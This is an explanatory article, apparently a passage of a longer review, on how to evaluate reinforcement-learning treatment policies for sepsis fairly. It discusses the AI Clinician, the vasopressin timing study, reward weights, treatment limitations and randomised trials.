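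Simulations suggest that the harm from resampling data into fixed time steps can be serious and hard to notice. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a simple navigation task and a diabetes simulator, which lets researchers try a policy on simulated patients instead of estimating its value. Policies trained on data with fixed time steps did significantly worse in live use, and standard off-policy evaluation could miss the decline. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a related simulated trial, found that retrospective evaluation can't detect the problem if the test data have the same artificial time steps. It warns that results from such evaluations could be used to justify a clinical trial too early.

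### Reading the patients' notes

None of these estimates shows whether a policy's advice makes sense for a particular patient. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) proposes a simple check. Researchers pick the cases in which the policy is most surprising, simulate what the model predicts will happen, and have a clinician compare the simulation with the patient's notes. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions, and examined two patients closely.

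One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, although her notes included signs of fluid in the lungs, which this treatment could have made worse. Doctors had chosen the policy's combination for only 6 patients in that state, all of whom survived. Of those who received the usual treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is almost no evidence that the policy's combination is better.

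Other states showed the same pattern. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had chosen it an average of about six times per state. Their most common choice involved no vasopressor in 99 of those states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100. Lucky results in tiny samples may therefore explain part of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors, as may missed treatment limitations and doctors starting these drugs too late.

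The other patient had collapsed, and doctors later found advanced lung cancer. He was alive after 90 days in all five simulations under the learned policy. In reality, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and his doctors moved him to comfort measures 12 days after the data ended. He died soon afterwards, too late for the AI Clinician's exclusion rule to apply.

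Ji and colleagues suggest that the patient's doctors may have been aiming for comfort while the model was optimising for survival. It seems more likely that the doctors changed their goal later, because they were still giving him vasopressors and antibiotics during the recorded period. Either way, a comparison based on survival would count his death against the doctors and credit the policy with saving him, even though better doses of fluid and vasopressor could not have cured his cancer.

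Two patients chosen for being extreme can't show how common such cases are, but they can help researchers decide what to count next. For example, after noticing that the model sent the first patient home while she was still on a vasopressor, Ji and colleagues checked the other patients. In the simulations, 53% of those who left intensive care and survived were still on the drug at the end, compared with 5% in the real data.

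Researchers can also ask clinicians to judge a policy's recommendations. According to Park and colleagues, studies with clinicians suggest that the recommendations are often spurious. Such reviews would be more informative if the clinicians first wrote down the goal they saw for each patient. This would help distinguish disagreement with the policy's reward, as when a doctor rejects a dose because the patient is dying, from disagreement with its prediction, as when a doctor rejects a dose because it would flood the patient's lungs.

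Automated checks may help too. A paper scheduled for AMIA's *Code Red on the Range* session at a medical informatics conference in November 2026 proposes "counterfactual clinical audits" to find dangerous behaviour in sepsis policies that standard metrics miss, such as giving less vasopressor as lactate rises. A policy might have learned this from doctors who were withdrawing treatment from dying patients, in which case it would be copying a change in the goal of care as if it were an ordinary dosing decision.

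### A vasopressin rule judged on deaths

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent recent comparison. It examines when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first choice. The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The rule gave an hourly decision on whether to start vasopressin.

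The researchers set the weights in the reward themselves. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study for intensive care doctors, lists them:

- −20 for death
- +1 for each hour alive
- +3 for a fall in the SOFA score
- +1 each for lower lactate, a recovery in blood pressure to at least 65 mmHg, and a lower dose of norepinephrine

The Bottom Line objects that these values look arbitrary and aren't based on patients' preferences. On the first two items alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies there after 44 hours. A patient who dies after 100 hours gets 80 points, twice as many as one who recovers and leaves after 40 hours. The other items may offset some of this, but nobody would choose this scoring as a goal of care.

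The study's main outcome was death in hospital, which is easier to interpret than a higher score on the reward. Doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of the patients. Under the rule, 87% would have received it, usually earlier and while their norepinephrine dose was lower. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were also lower, but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same. The researchers had no data on survivors' later functional or cognitive status.

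In sensitivity analyses, however, the results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted each part of the reward equally or used two-hour time steps. Equal weights are no more arbitrary than the original ones, so the apparent benefit depends partly on a choice that nobody has justified.

Treatment limitations could also explain some of the benefit. The Bottom Line lists two exclusions, repeat episodes of shock and missing laboratory values. If a doctor didn't add vasopressin because the patient had refused further treatment, the decision would usually conflict with the rule, and the patient would probably die.

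Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured variable could fully explain their result if it were associated with both mortality and agreement with the rule by a factor of about 1.46. In the eICU data described earlier, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.9 times as high for patients with limits on resuscitation as for those under full therapy, and 3 times as high for those under comfort care. Treatment limitations could therefore easily have a strong enough association with mortality. It is unknown whether enough patients had them to explain the result, or how much they affected the use of vasopressin. Repeating the analysis without these patients would be a useful test, at least in the eICU part of the data, where most admissions have a code status entry.

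Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says that the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The researchers call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. HospiMedica reports that they plan to introduce it in real clinical settings.

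### What a randomised trial could settle

Randomising which patients a policy treats should balance out differences in severity and in patients' wishes, and it removes the need to estimate the policy's value from other patients' records. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the REINFORCE trial, which tested reinforcement learning in a safer setting by personalising messages to patients about taking their medication. For sepsis, the studies that the AI Clinician's developers registered were steps towards a randomised trial.

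A current trial, VASSPR, addresses part of the vasopressin question without a learned policy. It randomly assigns groups of patients to a lower or a higher threshold for adding vasopressin, according to the University of Aberdeen. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the lower threshold as a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In the retrospective study, the learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, and the doctors started it at 0.37. The trial has 2,050 participants and was due to complete its main outcome in July 2026.

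VASSPR could show whether starting earlier helps. If it does, a simple threshold might provide most of the benefit, and a learned policy would have to improve on both that threshold and usual care. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, which is a reason to be cautious about the 19%.

Even a perfect trial would not settle whose goal should count. If a policy reduced deaths but left more survivors dependent on dialysis, the trial would measure both effects accurately, but someone would still have to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

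### What should a fair comparison report?

To compare a learned policy fairly with observed practice, researchers should report the full reward, including the weights, the discount factor and the date after which deaths no longer count. They should also report who chose these and whether they were chosen before anyone saw the results. If the reward came from doctors' own decisions, researchers should say that this biases the doctors' score upwards.

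Researchers should list the patients they excluded, with reasons. An exclusion based on a recorded order is much better than one based on how soon the patient died. If the goal changed during the stay, it is defensible either to count the eventual death against all earlier doses or to end the analysis at the order for comfort care. Both approaches have a bias. The first can attribute the effect of a later decision to an earlier dose, and the second can leave out a death that poor treatment caused. Reporting both would show how much the results depend on this choice.

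A comparison should report single outcomes, such as deaths, kidney support and days in intensive care, alongside the combined score. It should also report the combined score under other plausible weights, to show whether a policy's lead depends on the weights chosen.

Finally, a comparison should report separately on patients for whom survival was not the only goal. In an invented example, a study estimates that a policy would reduce deaths from 195 to 166 per 1,000 patients:

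| Order at the time of the decisions | Patients | Deaths under doctors | Estimated deaths under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 900 | 135 | 126 |
| Treatment limited | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 166 |

The policy appears to prevent 29 deaths, but 20 of these are among the 100 patients with a treatment limitation. It may have achieved this by giving them treatments they had refused. For patients under full treatment, there are 9 fewer deaths among 900, an improvement of one percentage point. This much smaller benefit might still be worthwhile.

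For the other 100, a researcher could report how often the policy would have respected the limitation. For those who had accepted some treatments, the researcher could assess survival with the policy restricted to the treatments they allowed. For patients under comfort care, the comparison would need different outcomes, such as pain or whether they were awake when their families visited.
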